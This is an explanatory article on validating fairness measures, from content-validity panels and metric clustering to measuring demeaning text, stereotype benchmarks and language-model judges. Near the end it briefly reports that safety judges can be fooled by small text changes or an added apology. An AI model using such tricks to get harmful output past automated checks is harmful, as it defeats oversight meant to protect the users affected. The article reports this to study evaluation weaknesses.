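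An employer could adapt this method to fairness. The employer would start with a definition, such as that a fair hiring system judges people on relevant grounds, makes mistakes equally often in each group and lets applicants correct them. It would then write several items for each part of the definition, more than it expects to keep. A panel of people who know the subject would label every item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The employer would keep the items that enough panelists called essential, and check that these still cover every part of the definition.

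Lawshe turned the votes into a content validity ratio, or CVR. If *n* of *N* judges call an item essential,

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all the judges call the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. A panel of ten might vote like this:

| Item | "Essential" votes | CVR | Needs 9 votes | Needs a CVR of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system uses only information relevant to the job | 10 | 1 | keep | keep |
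| Qualified people have the same chance in every group | 9 | 0.8 | keep | keep |
| Rejected applicants get specific reasons | 8 | 0.6 | drop | keep |
| Each group gets the same share of jobs | 5 | 0 | drop | drop |
| The system makes up for past exclusion | 3 | −0.4 | drop | drop |

The last two columns differ because researchers have disagreed about the cut-off. Lawshe's colleague Lowell Schipper calculated how high the ratio must be for luck to be an unlikely explanation. He assumed that each judge in effect tosses a coin between "essential" and the other two labels. The chance of at least eight heads in ten tosses is 56/1,024, or about 0.055, just over the usual limit of 0.05. The chance of at least nine is about 0.011. So an item needs nine votes, and Schipper's cut-off of 0.62 for ten judges correctly excludes the item with a ratio of 0.6.

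The cut-offs in Schipper's table mostly fall as panels grow, but rise from 0.75 for eight judges to 0.78 for nine. This is because votes come in whole numbers. Seven votes out of eight give 0.75, and eight out of nine give 0.78. Wilson and colleagues suspected a mistake and published a replacement table. Under their method, the cut-off for ten judges is about 0.52, so the item about reasons would pass. In *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, Ayre and Scally (2014) found that the replacement was wrong and the original almost entirely right. Wilson and colleagues had misread the output of a spreadsheet function, which left them one vote short for every panel size. They had also omitted a standard correction for approximating whole numbers with a smooth curve.

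An employer can therefore use Lawshe's table or, better, Ayre and Scally's exact one. But even a correct cut-off is calculated as if the judges voted by tossing coins, which is unrealistic. If they instead picked one of the three labels at random, seven votes out of ten would be enough to rule out luck. A larger panel also needs a smaller share of the votes to rule out luck. A panel of seven has to be unanimous, while a panel of 40 needs only 26 votes, so an item can stay in even if more than a third of the judges think that fairness doesn't require it.

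### Whether an item fits its definition

Lawshe asked judges how important each item was. Another approach is to give judges definitions and ask which one each item matches. *Content Validation Guidelines*, by Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues, examines two such methods. Both measure *definitional correspondence*, which is how well the items match the definition of their own construct, and *definitional distinctiveness*, which is how much better they match that definition than those of neighboring constructs.

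In the first method, from James Anderson and David Gerbing, judges sort items into boxes labeled with definitions. Suppose the boxes are fairness, accuracy and convenience, and 20 judges sort two items that an employer wrote for fairness:

| Item | Fairness | Accuracy | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people have the same chance in every group | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| The system usually picks the best applicant | 8 | 11 | 1 |

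Correspondence is the share of judges who choose the intended box, so it is 0.85 for the first item and 0.40 for the second. To get distinctiveness, we subtract the votes for the most popular wrong box from the votes for the intended box, then divide by 20. The first item scores (17 − 3)/20 = 0.70, and the second scores (8 − 11)/20 = −0.15. The employer should drop or rewrite the second item, because 11 of the 20 judges think it describes accuracy.

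In the second method, from Timothy Hinkin and Bruce Tracey, judges rate how well each item matches every definition, for example from 1 to 7. Suppose a fairness item averages 6 for fairness, 4.5 for accuracy and 3 for convenience. Colquitt and colleagues measure correspondence by dividing the fairness rating by 7, the top of the scale, which gives 0.86. For distinctiveness, they average the differences between the fairness rating and the other two, 1.5 and 3, and divide by 6, the largest possible difference, which gives 0.375.

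To find out what counts as a good result, they collected all 112 new scales that four leading journals of management and applied psychology published from 2010 to 2016. They recruited 6,240 working Americans online as judges and used the answers of the 5,150 who passed their checks. Although researchers in this field developed these methods, 33 of the 56 articles that introduced the scales reported no content validation of any kind, whereas only one left out reliability.

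The resulting benchmarks are somewhat generous. The median distinctiveness in the sorting task was 0.63, which is labeled "strong" even though that label is supposed to start at the 60th percentile. Results also depend on which neighboring constructs the researcher picks. Colquitt and colleagues would call a distinctiveness of 0.67 "very strong" if scores on the neighboring scales correlate closely with scores on the new one, but only "moderate" if they don't. An employer could make its fairness items look distinctive by comparing them with an unrelated construct, such as punctuality.

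Neither method can detect an omission, as Colquitt and colleagues acknowledge. If the employer never writes an item about appeals, no judge will sort or rate one, and the other items may still get perfect scores. Lawshe's ratio has the same limitation. Panels therefore test only half of substantive validity, whether the measure contains anything that doesn't belong. Colquitt and colleagues suggest also asking judges how fully the items cover the definition and what they would add. They would use experts for this because it takes extensive knowledge of the subject. For fairness, the people affected often have that knowledge. An expert in statistics could easily miss that a measure omits the demeaning use of "inspirational" for disabled people.

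### Panels and scales for algorithmic fairness

In 2021 Christopher Starke and colleagues reviewed studies of how people perceive algorithmic fairness and found no validated scale that covered its several dimensions. The closest later attempts don't clearly provide one.

The one with the most relevant title is Mishra and Khazanchi (2025), in *Perceived Fairness and the Machine Learning Development Process*. They held online focus groups with developers from three organizations. Twenty people signed up and nine came. The researchers found six themes in the discussions, including data, model design and business rules, and combined them with earlier work on justice in organizations. The result is a framework in which perceived fairness has three attributes and eleven sub-attributes:

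| Attribute | Sub-attributes |
|---|---|
| Transparency | traceability, explainability, fidelity |
| Accountability | accuracy, consistency, correctability, ethicality, governance |
| Representativeness | how developers consider the population in the development process, in training the model and in interpreting its outputs |

Mishra and Khazanchi define a construct but leave the survey that would measure it to future work, so a panel has no items to judge yet. Some of their definitions would probably do badly in a sorting task. They define accuracy as the ability to ensure and demonstrate the "validity and precision" of the process, and fidelity as the ability to ensure and demonstrate its validity based on explanations. A judge could reasonably sort an item about demonstrating that a model is valid under either accuracy or fidelity, which belong to different attributes.

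The framework's overall definition also requires systems to be impartial to all users in their outcomes, but it seems to leave out a direct check of whether different groups get similar outcomes, such as whether group B got fewer jobs. The closest of the eleven sub-attributes is correctability, which includes detecting and correcting bias. This gap may exist because the focus groups consisted of people who build such systems and included nobody who had been turned down by one.

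*Measuring Workers' Perceptions of Algorithmic Control* took this testing further, but for a different construct, the use of algorithms to steer what workers do. The researchers wrote a pool of items and refined them with five academic experts and three workers managed by algorithms. Then 98 workers rated the items to check their content. This produced a set of items for algorithmic control in general and for each of its seven sub-dimensions. These items can't replace a fairness scale, because a worker might feel closely controlled by a system and still think it fair. But a fairness panel could also use people from the affected group as judges, as this study did.

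Other researchers borrow categories from the study of justice at work. Juijn, Stoimenova and colleagues (2023) did this in *Perceived Algorithmic Fairness using Organizational Justice Theory*, which studied crowdworkers' opinions of algorithmic hiring but did not aim to build a scale. Borrowing saves work, but researchers still have to check that categories developed for human managers cover what people expect of software.

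### Components that only a minority thinks essential

Suppose the employer's hiring test is online, and three of the ten judges are blind and use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud. These three call it essential that the test work with a screen reader. The other seven, who can see the page, call this useful but not essential. The CVR is −0.4, so the employer drops the item, and its definition of a fair hiring system now allows a test that blind people can't take.

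A bigger panel with the same share of blind judges would not raise the ratio, since 12 blind judges out of 40 still gives −0.4. An item that only a minority of judges considers essential always gets a negative ratio, however strongly they feel and however good their reasons are. The calculation also treats "useful" and "not necessary" the same, so the item would have received the same score if all seven sighted judges had rated it "not necessary".

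Matching items to definitions doesn't remove the problem. In Colquitt and colleagues' study, 77 percent of the judges were white and 8 percent were African American. If every African American judge matched an item to fairness and nobody else did, its correspondence would be 0.08. This may not matter much for a scale of job satisfaction, but fairness measures exist largely to protect people whom a majority might overlook.

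A cut-off is still useful, because without one a single judge could add anything to the definition, and a few hiring managers could insist that a fair system has to be cheap. The risk to the minority also depends on what the judges are asked. If the definition already requires that every applicant be able to take the test, a sighted judge can see that the item about screen readers matches it. The minority is most at risk when judges decide what the definition requires, which is in effect what they do when they answer Lawshe's question about a contested construct. Lawshe originally asked whether a job requires a skill, and the answer didn't depend on the vote, since a typist needs to be able to spell even if the panel disagrees.

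The employer could instead run a separate panel for each affected group and keep any item that passes in at least one. Each panel would need five or more judges, because under Schipper's assumption four judges would agree by luck one time in 16, and five only one time in 32. This would keep the item about screen readers, but it would also make the definition longer, and groups may want incompatible things. One panel could consider it essential to favor people whom employers excluded in the past, while another considers it essential to ignore group membership. The employer would then have to choose and give its reasons, since no ratio can resolve the conflict. At a minimum, it could publish the dropped items with each group's votes, so that readers can see whose concerns are missing.

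### Testing structure with a questionnaire

Once the items are settled, researchers can test how they fit together using patterns in people's answers. The usual method is factor analysis, which explains correlations between items with a smaller number of underlying factors.

Suppose a questionnaire asks rejected applicants whether the employer was polite, whether it avoided rude remarks, whether it explained its decision and whether the explanation made sense. If each item has a correlation of 0.8 with its own factor, and the two factors have a correlation of *φ*, the model predicts these correlations between items:

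$$\text{same factor: } 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64, \qquad \text{different factors: } 0.8 \times 0.8 \times \varphi.$$

If respect and explanation are really one dimension, *φ* is 1 and all the correlations should be about 0.64. If they are separate dimensions with *φ* = 0.5, the two items on politeness should still correlate at 0.64 with each other, but at only 0.32 with the items on explanation. Researchers compare these predictions with the real answers. A model with more factors nearly always fits the data better because it has more numbers to adjust. Researchers therefore also check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

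Jason Colquitt, who later led the work on definitional correspondence, tested a questionnaire about justice at work this way in 2001, with one sample of university students and one of employees. Earlier researchers had disagreed about how many kinds of justice there were. Some treated politeness and explanation as parts of the procedure, and others combined them into a single "interactional" kind. Colquitt found that four dimensions fitted the answers significantly better than two or three:

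- distributive justice, concerning who gets what
- procedural justice, concerning how people reach decisions
- interpersonal justice, concerning politeness and respect
- informational justice, concerning explanations

These correspond fairly closely to four components that a definition of a fair system might include: outcomes, procedure, respect and explanation. People who are satisfied with one of the last two are often dissatisfied with the other, which is a reason to report them separately.

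*Investigating the Development of a Global Measure of Organizational Justice* found a different structure. It screened a set of items, mostly from published research, kept 48 and tested four existing models of their dimensions. None fit the answers adequately, but three other models fit better. One had four dimensions plus a general factor for justice as a whole. Another had the general factor plus one factor for justice and one for injustice. The third had three factors, called systemic justice, distributive justice and distributive injustice.

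Justice and injustice may have appeared as separate dimensions, rather than opposite ends of one, because people judge them differently or because they answer negatively worded questions differently. Colquitt and colleagues found that the few scales with reverse-worded items did worse on all four of their statistics, so the wording may be responsible. The structure also varied somewhat between work contexts such as hiring and performance appraisal, and a single measure for all contexts would be difficult to build, according to the study. If the structure changes between two decisions by the same kind of employer, a questionnaire developed for hiring may not work for bail.

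Even a stable result from factor analysis would answer only part of the structural question. It could indicate that people experience respect and outcomes as separate things, but whether a polite letter makes up for an unfair rejection depends on how the definition combines its parts.

### Clusters of fairness metrics

Two groups of computer scientists have looked for similar patterns in fairness metrics, using the scores of many trained models instead of people's answers. They aim to shorten the list of metrics that a developer has to check.

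Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, took 30 metrics from an IBM toolkit, 26 that assess a model's decisions and four that assess only the data. They used seven datasets, including COMPAS, German credit records and data on Titanic passengers. On each dataset they trained an ordinary model and two models designed to be fairer, using 25 splits of the data. The metrics often gave conflicting results. For the ordinary models, the share of the 26 metrics on which the model counted as unfair ranged from 23 percent, on data about students' grades, to 77 percent, on the Titanic data.

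The researchers then computed how closely the rankings that each pair of metrics produced agreed, and grouped metrics that moved together. The 26 metrics formed seven clusters:

| What the metrics in the cluster compare | Number of metrics |
|---|---|
| selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and false negative rates, by group | 8 |
| inequality between groups | 6 |
| overall errors, and errors among people the system rejects | 4 |
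| inequality between individuals | 3 |
| errors among people the system selects | 2 |
| average gaps in error rates, and a measure for combinations of groups | 2 |
| the overall selection rate | 1 |

The four metrics for data formed three more clusters. Majumder and colleagues recommend deciding which kind of fairness matters, finding the clusters that match it, and testing one metric from each.

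Some clusters reflect real conflicts between measures. On the COMPAS data, one of the fairer methods, which reweights the training examples, reduced the gap in true positive rates from 27 percentage points to less than one. But the gap in errors among people who got the favorable prediction grew from 4 points to 14. Knowing that these two measures belong to different clusters is useful because a developer who checked only the first would have missed the change in the second.

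Checking only one metric per cluster can mislead. The largest cluster includes both the ratio of selection rates and the difference in true positive rates, which are 0.60 and zero in the hiring example. An employer following the advice would report an unfair system if it chose the first metric and a fair one if it chose the second. Majumder and colleagues warn that choosing a single metric is risky when the metrics in a cluster give conflicting results, but the employer has to compute the others to find out whether they do.

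Two metrics can rank models in the same order and still lead to different verdicts, even when one is a function of the other. The coefficient of variation, a measure of inequality between individuals, is defined as twice the square root of another such measure, the generalized entropy index, so the two always rank models in the same order. But the study counted any value up to 0.1 as fair for both. On the German credit data, the index was about 0.08, which counts as fair, and the coefficient was about 0.55, which counts as unfair. With these cut-offs, the verdicts differ whenever the index is between 0.0025 and 0.1.

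A metric can also end up alone in a cluster because it doesn't measure fairness. The overall selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the system selects, and it involves no comparison between groups or individuals. Majumder and colleagues gave it an ideal value of zero, so only a system that selected almost nobody could pass, and all seven datasets failed. They label it an "intermediate" metric, but anyone who literally took one metric from each cluster would include it, whereas a panel of judges would probably have removed it quickly.

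They also propose ignoring the two clusters concerning inequality between individuals and between groups, because their values hardly changed from one model to another. A metric that barely varies doesn't help in choosing between those models, but the models may all share the same fault. If no employer in a sample hears appeals, a metric for appeals will be zero every time, but that is not a good reason to leave appeals out of the definition of fairness.

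### Correlations that depend on the models

Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) expected the relationships between metrics to change with the data and the type of model, so they built a tool to estimate those relationships for each case. They used 16 metrics that compare groups, and tested the tool mainly on COMPAS, census incomes, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. The tool trains 1,000 models on random samples with different mixes of the two groups and of good and bad outcomes, which makes the models differ in how they treat the groups. It discards inaccurate models, computes the correlation between each pair of metrics, repeats the process 30 times and averages the results. It then selects a small set of metrics to represent the rest.

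The correlations depended on both the data and the type of model. Metrics were more closely related in simple linear models than in neural networks, so a developer who uses a neural network generally has to check more of them. This is a reason to be careful with Majumder and colleagues' clusters, since the ordinary models used to produce them were all of one linear type.

Anahideh and colleagues also tested how reducing one kind of unfairness affected the others. On the credit data, a method that narrowed the gap in true positive rates also narrowed the gap in selection rates. Reducing the combined gap in true and false positive rates made predictive parity worse, and those two metrics had a correlation of only 0.02. Such tests are more useful than a fixed list of clusters to a developer who wants to know the side effects of a repair.

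One of their conclusions is wrong, however. They report a strong negative correlation between the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false negative rates, and infer that reducing one gap will widen the other. But a group's false negative rate is one minus its true positive rate, so the two gaps are always the same size with opposite signs. The negative correlation follows from this algebra, whatever the data. Suppose a system selects 80 percent of qualified people in group A and 60 percent in group B, and so rejects 20 percent and 40 percent. If the employer raises group B's rate to 80 percent, the system rejects 20 percent of qualified people in each group, and both gaps disappear.

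Majumder and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring the sign of a correlation when they form clusters. But they make a different mistake in explaining the largest cluster, where they write that the true positive rate is one minus the *false positive* rate. In group B of the hiring example, those rates are 0.80 and 0.086, which don't add up to one. True and false positive rates can move independently, so when they move together, it is because of the data and the models.

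The choice of models can produce almost any correlation. In the hiring example, suppose group A's results stay the same, with 50 people selected, 40 of them qualified. Now compare two sets of three systems that differ only in how they treat group B, where 30 of 100 applicants are qualified:

| | Selected from B | Of these, qualified | Ratio of true positive rates | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
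| First set | 30 | 24 | 1 | 0.60 |
| | 25 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| | 20 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Second set | 30 | 24 | 1 | 0.60 |
| | 40 | 24 | 1 | 0.80 |
| | 50 | 24 | 1 | 1 |

In the first set, all the systems have the same precision, and the two ratios are perfectly correlated. A researcher who studied only these systems would conclude that one metric can represent the other. In the second set, the ratio of selection rates rises from 0.60 to 1 while the ratio of true positive rates stays constant. The metrics have the same definitions in both sets and measure the same two aspects of fairness.

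Correlations can also change because people rely on them. Suppose every employer in a sample who gives rejected applicants specific reasons also hears appeals. An auditor could save time by checking only the rejection letters. Once employers learn this, some will write better letters and stop hearing appeals, but the auditor's results will look as good as before.

The components that make up a construct need not correlate, unlike indicators that are effects of it. If employers with equal error rates were no more likely than others to hear appeals, factor analysis would put error rates and appeals on separate dimensions. A researcher building a scale of job satisfaction might drop one of two items that separated this way. But if a definition of fair hiring requires both equal error rates and appeals, their lack of correlation is a reason to measure each separately.

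## Defining unfairness for systems that generate text

The hiring system either selects or rejects each applicant, so an auditor can count its decisions. Suppose the employer also uses a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a request (a *prompt*), to draft its rejection letters. A letter can be courteous, curt, patronizing or insulting, and none of the four parity criteria measures these differences.

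A letter contains no single decision to compare between groups. Many different letters would be acceptable, so there is no one correct answer from which to compute a true positive rate. The pool of cases is also a problem. The employer had 200 applicants, but the same model may write poems, medical advice and job references for millions of people, and their requests affect what it writes. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore puts less weight on enforcing fair outcomes. It recommends that companies supplying models disclose whom they serve, and that companies deploying them test them rigorously, because deployers are closer to the users.

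The difficulty comes more from the task than from the technology. If the employer asks the model to answer yes or no to each application, all four criteria apply again.

### From "demeaning" to a number

When a system generates open-ended text, researchers have to decide what to count. Wallach and colleagues use a measure of demeaning text to distinguish a definition from the instrument used to measure it. Their example is a good one to work through because each step requires a choice.

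The first choice is which social groups to cover. The example from Wallach and colleagues covers women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and they acknowledge that choosing some groups gives the others lower priority. They start with Su Lin Blodgett's 2021 definition, which covers text that has dehumanizing or offensive associations or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two careful readers could easily disagree about what threatens someone's dignity, so Wallach and colleagues narrow the definition to linguistic patterns that a reader can look for. These include comparing a group's members to an animal, an object or a disease, calling for them to be treated like animals, and attributing the qualities of an object to them. A text's score is the number of times these patterns occur in it, and the score for a set of texts is the sum of the individual scores.

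The annotators who do the counting could be sociolinguists, who are good at spotting patterns; members of the groups, who may recognize things that outsiders miss; or crowdworkers, who are cheapest but may need more training. They all need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples. Without counterexamples, they might count a disabled woman's description of being compared to an animal as demeaning. A company that used the scores to suppress demeaning text could then block people who want help writing about their own lives.

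The result also depends on which texts the researchers collect. Suppose system A produces 2 demeaning passages per 1,000 replies in ordinary use and 300 per 1,000 when users try to provoke it, while system B produces 5 and 100. An ordinary user is better off with A, but a company worried about deliberate misuse would prefer B. Wallach and colleagues therefore want researchers to choose which texts to sample according to the purpose of the measurement. This is hardest for a system that nobody has used yet. Researchers can't just reuse prompts from an older system, because what people type depends on the system's earlier replies. They may simulate users instead, but they must show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

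### What the list of patterns leaves out

A reply that contains a slur and calls a disabled man "inspirational" for going to work scores zero under the five patterns above, because they cover neither slurs nor patronizing praise. Both omissions are flaws in what the definition includes, since annotators can follow their guidelines perfectly and still report nothing.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller list. It divides harmful text into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, and lists twenty patterns for demeaning alone. These include slurs and "glorifies", such as describing a group as "so brave in the face of so much adversity".

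Corvi and colleagues draw on a theory of language that separates the words of an utterance, what a speaker does by saying them, and the effects on the world. "Can you pass the salt?" is a question in form, but the speaker is making a request, and the effect may be that someone passes the salt. A list of forbidden words is therefore a poor measure, since most of the twenty patterns need no particular word. Counting the patterns measures what a system does, but not the harm itself, which is an effect. For example, Corvi and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a system's outputs alone whether people withdraw from public debate. That would take studies of how people behave over time.

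Some categories on the longer list are hard to tell apart. Corvi and colleagues distinguish stereotyping from demeaning by whether the text treats some characteristic as the mark of an authentic member of the group. Demeaning text is not supposed to do this, yet one of their patterns for it has the example "They're not a real [social group member]", which seems to be only about authenticity. They also mention "inspiration porn", holding up disabled people as inspiring, as a form of stereotyping, although glorification is on the list for demeaning. An annotator could reasonably put the sentence about the disabled man under either heading or both. The choice would change a score for demeaning text, and a total across both headings might count the sentence twice.

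Erasure is harder still because it is often an absence. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) observes that Corvi and colleagues define an act of erasing, such as stating that a group does not exist, but do not quite define erasure itself. Suppose a model writes 100 love stories and none has a gay couple. An annotator could not mark the fault in any single story, because it appears only in the whole set. To call it a fault, the researcher also has to decide roughly how many gay couples there should have been.

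### Whether to add the counts

The bug that left one pattern out of the total was a failure of structure, and it can change which group appears to be demeaned most. Suppose annotators find 10 demeaning passages about women, 8 of which compare them to objects, and 7 about people with disabilities, 1 of which makes such a comparison. If the software drops comparisons to objects, it reports 2 and 6, and the company concludes that its system mostly demeans disabled people.

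Fixing the bug restores the sum in the definition, but the sum may be the wrong rule. One invented output is a birthday speech that four times compares people over 40 to babies. Another is a short story with one slur for disabled people and one remark that reduces a woman to her legs.

| | Birthday speech | Short story |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons to babies | 4 | 0 |
| Slurs | 0 | 1 |
| Objectifying remarks | 0 | 1 |
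| First rule: add all occurrences | 4 | 2 |
| Second rule: count the different patterns present | 1 | 2 |

The speech is worse under the first rule, but the story is worse under the second. Both rules have a basis in the same research program. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the same argument, describes software that records only whether each pattern is present in an output. Adding up those records gives the second rule.

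Both rules count a slur as much as an objectifying remark, but many people would say that a slur is worse. If a slur counts *w* times as much as the other patterns, the story scores *w* + 1 under the first rule, so it ties with the speech when *w* is 3 and scores worse when *w* is higher. Any choice of *w*, including 1, is a moral judgment. Researchers could ask members of the groups to compare pairs of outputs and infer the weights from their answers, though women and disabled people might well disagree about whose insults are worse.

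Adding seems acceptable if the researcher reports the total as a number of demeaning passages. The total is much harder to defend as a measure of how demeaning a system is. It also grows with the length of the replies, so a system that writes longer replies will look worse unless the researcher divides by the number of words. And a total of 30 could mean that all the passages concern disabled people or that they are spread evenly over the three groups. Someone who thinks unfairness is about unequal treatment will want a measure that distinguishes these two cases.

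### Fair equality of chances

Kimberly Truong, Annette Zimmermann and Hoda Heidari propose such a definition in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*. They adapt a principle called fair equality of chances, which has three components:

- a harm or benefit *b* that results from the system's output
- morally arbitrary factors *s*, such as race, which should make no difference to it
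- morally decisive factors *d*, such as needs, rights or merit, which can justify a difference

A system *h* is fair if, for every level of *d* and every pair of values *s* and *s′*,

$$F^h(\cdot \mid s, d) = F^h(\cdot \mid s', d),$$

where *F* is the distribution of the harm or benefit. This has the same form as the economists' version of Rawls's equal opportunity, with effort replaced by anything that justifies a difference. A coding assistant may give better answers to people who know some programming, for instance, but among people who know equally much, race should not matter.

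The formula also determines how the components fit together. It compares whole distributions rather than averages, so a system that flatters half the members of a group and insults the other half can't satisfy it just by being neutral on average. The equality also has to hold at every level of *d*, so good treatment of beginners can't make up for bad treatment of experts.

No factor may be both arbitrary and decisive. This is hard to ensure when factors are correlated. For example, a paid subscription seems like a good reason for better service, but it also excludes poorer users. Truong and colleagues advise developers either to reduce such correlations or to set a justified threshold for when the factor counts as decisive.

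They try the framework on three published measures of stereotyping in generated text:

| Measure | What it computes | Factors treated as arbitrary | Factors treated as decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | how often the system uses words that set one group apart from a dominant group | gender, race | none |
| Counterfactual Sentiment Bias | how far the positive or negative tone shifts when the prompt names a different group | gender, country, occupation | none |
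| Psycholinguistic Norms | the average emotional ratings of the words used | gender, race, occupation, religion | none |

All three supposedly measure stereotyping, but they use unrelated scales, and none has a threshold for when a difference becomes unfair. They also miss different things. In one example, a model describing itself as a Black woman mentions her "rich, melanin-infused skin", while the white version mentions pale skin that reddens in the sun. The first measure can detect this, but a measure of tone may miss it because the words are pleasant. For the same reason, a measure of tone would probably rate calling disabled people inspirational as positive.

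The last column lists no decisive factors, so every difference counts as unfair. One test prompt asks for a story about a day in the life of a janitor or an office worker, and the model describes the janitor as miserable and exhausted and the office worker as relaxed. Truong and colleagues suggest that such a difference might reflect real differences in hours, pay and conditions.

It matters a lot whether the user or the model set those conditions. Suppose stories about night shifts average 0.35 on a scale of cheerfulness and stories about day shifts average 0.75, whatever the job. The model sets 80 percent of its janitor stories and 20 percent of its office stories at night. Janitors then average 0.43 and office workers 0.67, but the gap disappears when we compare stories set on the same shift. If the users specified the shifts, that is the right comparison. If the model chose them, the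 assumption that janitors work at night may be the stereotype, and treating the shift as a decisive factor would hide it. The formula gives the same result in both cases, so the researcher has to know which details came from the user.

Treating everyone alike can also be a mistake. Someone who mentions belonging to a minority when asking where to live may be better served by suggestions that take this into account. Truong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that capable models were good at recognizing when group membership should not matter but often failed to recognize when it should. Popular fairness benchmarks gave contradictory results because they reward equal treatment in every case.

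The definition covers only outcomes, not whether users can complain or get an explanation. It doesn't determine which factors are arbitrary, and it isn't meant to settle that dispute. It also deliberately excludes uses that are wrong in themselves, such as generating sexual images of real people, where equal quality for all groups would be irrelevant.

A system that demeans every group equally still satisfies the formula. Truong and colleagues partly deal with this gap by asking for thresholds of harm. They suggest that offensive replies 1 percent of the time might be tolerable in a general assistant but not in a mental health service. Such a threshold is a separate requirement that isn't part of the formula. Counting demeaning passages measures how often a system demeans people but not whether it demeans some groups more than others, so a developer who cares about both needs both measures.

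### Stereotype benchmarks

Most researchers have used *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, instead of defining unfairness this carefully. Two popular ones, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, test for stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence. A score of 50 percent supposedly means no bias.

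In 2021 Blodgett and colleagues audited benchmarks of this kind and found many faults. Some items had typos or missing words. Others changed several things at once, or compared groups and attributes that were not comparable. Many assumed American norms, although the benchmarks were meant for English speakers worldwide. One item was about whether an exchange student's liking for Norwegian salmon affects their choice of activities, and it is hard to see whom that stereotype would harm.

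Such faults can lower or raise a score. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs are faulty. A biased model prefers the stereotype in 48 of the 60 sound pairs and chooses at random in the rest, so it scores 68 instead of 80. Suppose instead that the 40 faults are all typos in the less stereotypical sentence. An unbiased model splits the sound pairs evenly but always prefers the stereotype in the faulty pairs, because that sentence has no typo, so it scores 70 instead of 50.

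Proofreading would fix the typos in both benchmarks, but they would still describe stereotypes only in general terms. Wallach and colleagues note that the crowdworkers who helped build the benchmarks had to rely on their own understanding of the term. Some may have counted true generalizations about a group as stereotypes, while others may not have.

Researchers have since built benchmarks with more groups, tasks and formats. One widely used successor is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), from 2022. A typical item describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is that nobody can know, so a model that picks one of them may be relying on a stereotype. Scoring is easy because each question has a correct answer, which free text lacks. But BBQ measures a narrower construct, because a model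 that answers its questions cautiously may still describe janitors as miserable when it writes free text.

Scores also depend on how the question is asked. *BiAxisBias* (2026) keeps the stereotypes in the test fixed and varies the wording and format to separate a model's bias from the effects of the test itself. It claims to estimate bias only within the range of conditions it declares, a more modest claim than most benchmarks make.

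Researchers neglect definitions well beyond the study of fairness. Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024 and reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in detail. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none, and slightly under half reported no evidence or argument that they measured what they were meant to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure for definitions combines two very different cases, so it is somewhat unfair as a criticism. On Jacobs and Wallach's view, a benchmark with a contested definition is acceptable if its makers state which understanding they chose. A benchmark with no definition can't be checked for content validity.

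### Language models as judges

Paying people to read thousands of replies is expensive, so researchers increasingly ask another language model to grade them. They usually validate this judge by showing that its grades correlate with human ones. Suppose ten people read the sentence about the inspirational man. Three, who are disabled, call it demeaning and the other seven don't, so the majority label is "not demeaning". A judge that agrees with every majority label will look perfect, even though it leaves out the disabled readers' objection whenever they are outvoted.

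*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* raises this concern for hate speech and other contested subjects, where disagreement among people is part of what researchers need to know. Language models used as judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, and researchers often take this agreement as a sign of quality even on such subjects.

Model judges may also not follow the definition they are given. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites evidence that they frequently apply their own interpretation of a criterion and confuse one criterion with another. Researchers are not always careful with definitions either. Of three studies that used model judges to grade the fluency of summaries from one well-known benchmark, one added irrelevant material to the benchmark's definition, one wrote its own and one gave none. If definitions of fluency vary this much, definitions of "demeaning" probably will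 too.

The judge may also be biased against the same groups as the system it grades. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), which tests how models stereotype speakers of different dialects, warns that its judge may reproduce the stereotypes under study and treats the scores as rough indicators only. Even a small bias in the judge can matter because demeaning text is fairly rare. Suppose a system writes 1,000 replies about each of two groups, and 10 in each set are demeaning. The judge catches 9 of the 10 in both sets, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless replies about group A and 4 percent of those about group B, perhaps because they quote a dialect it handles badly. It then reports about 19 demeaning replies for group A and 49 for group B, a gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

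Some judges are also easy to fool. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* describes safety judges that classified up to 100 percent of harmful outputs as harmless after small changes to the text, and others that could be misled by an added apology. An apology before a slur doesn't make it less of a slur, so a score that depends on the apology partly measures something outside the construct.

Human annotators have biases too, and this kind of material tires and distresses them. A model judge is probably easiest to defend when the definition consists of specific patterns, because people from the affected groups can then check a sample of its decisions pattern by pattern. If the model is told only to judge whether a text is fair, nobody can tell which understanding of fairness it applied.

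### What laboratories report

Companies that build large models publish a *system card* with most releases, describing how they tested the model. In mid-2026 the cards of two leading laboratories used the word "bias" for different constructs. Anthropic's card from June had one section on political even-handedness and another on BBQ. The card that OpenAI published in July for GPT-5.6 listed only one bias evaluation, first-person fairness, in less than a page. A buyer can't use these results to decide which company's model is less biased, because one company tested how its model treats political views and the other tested how its model treats different users.

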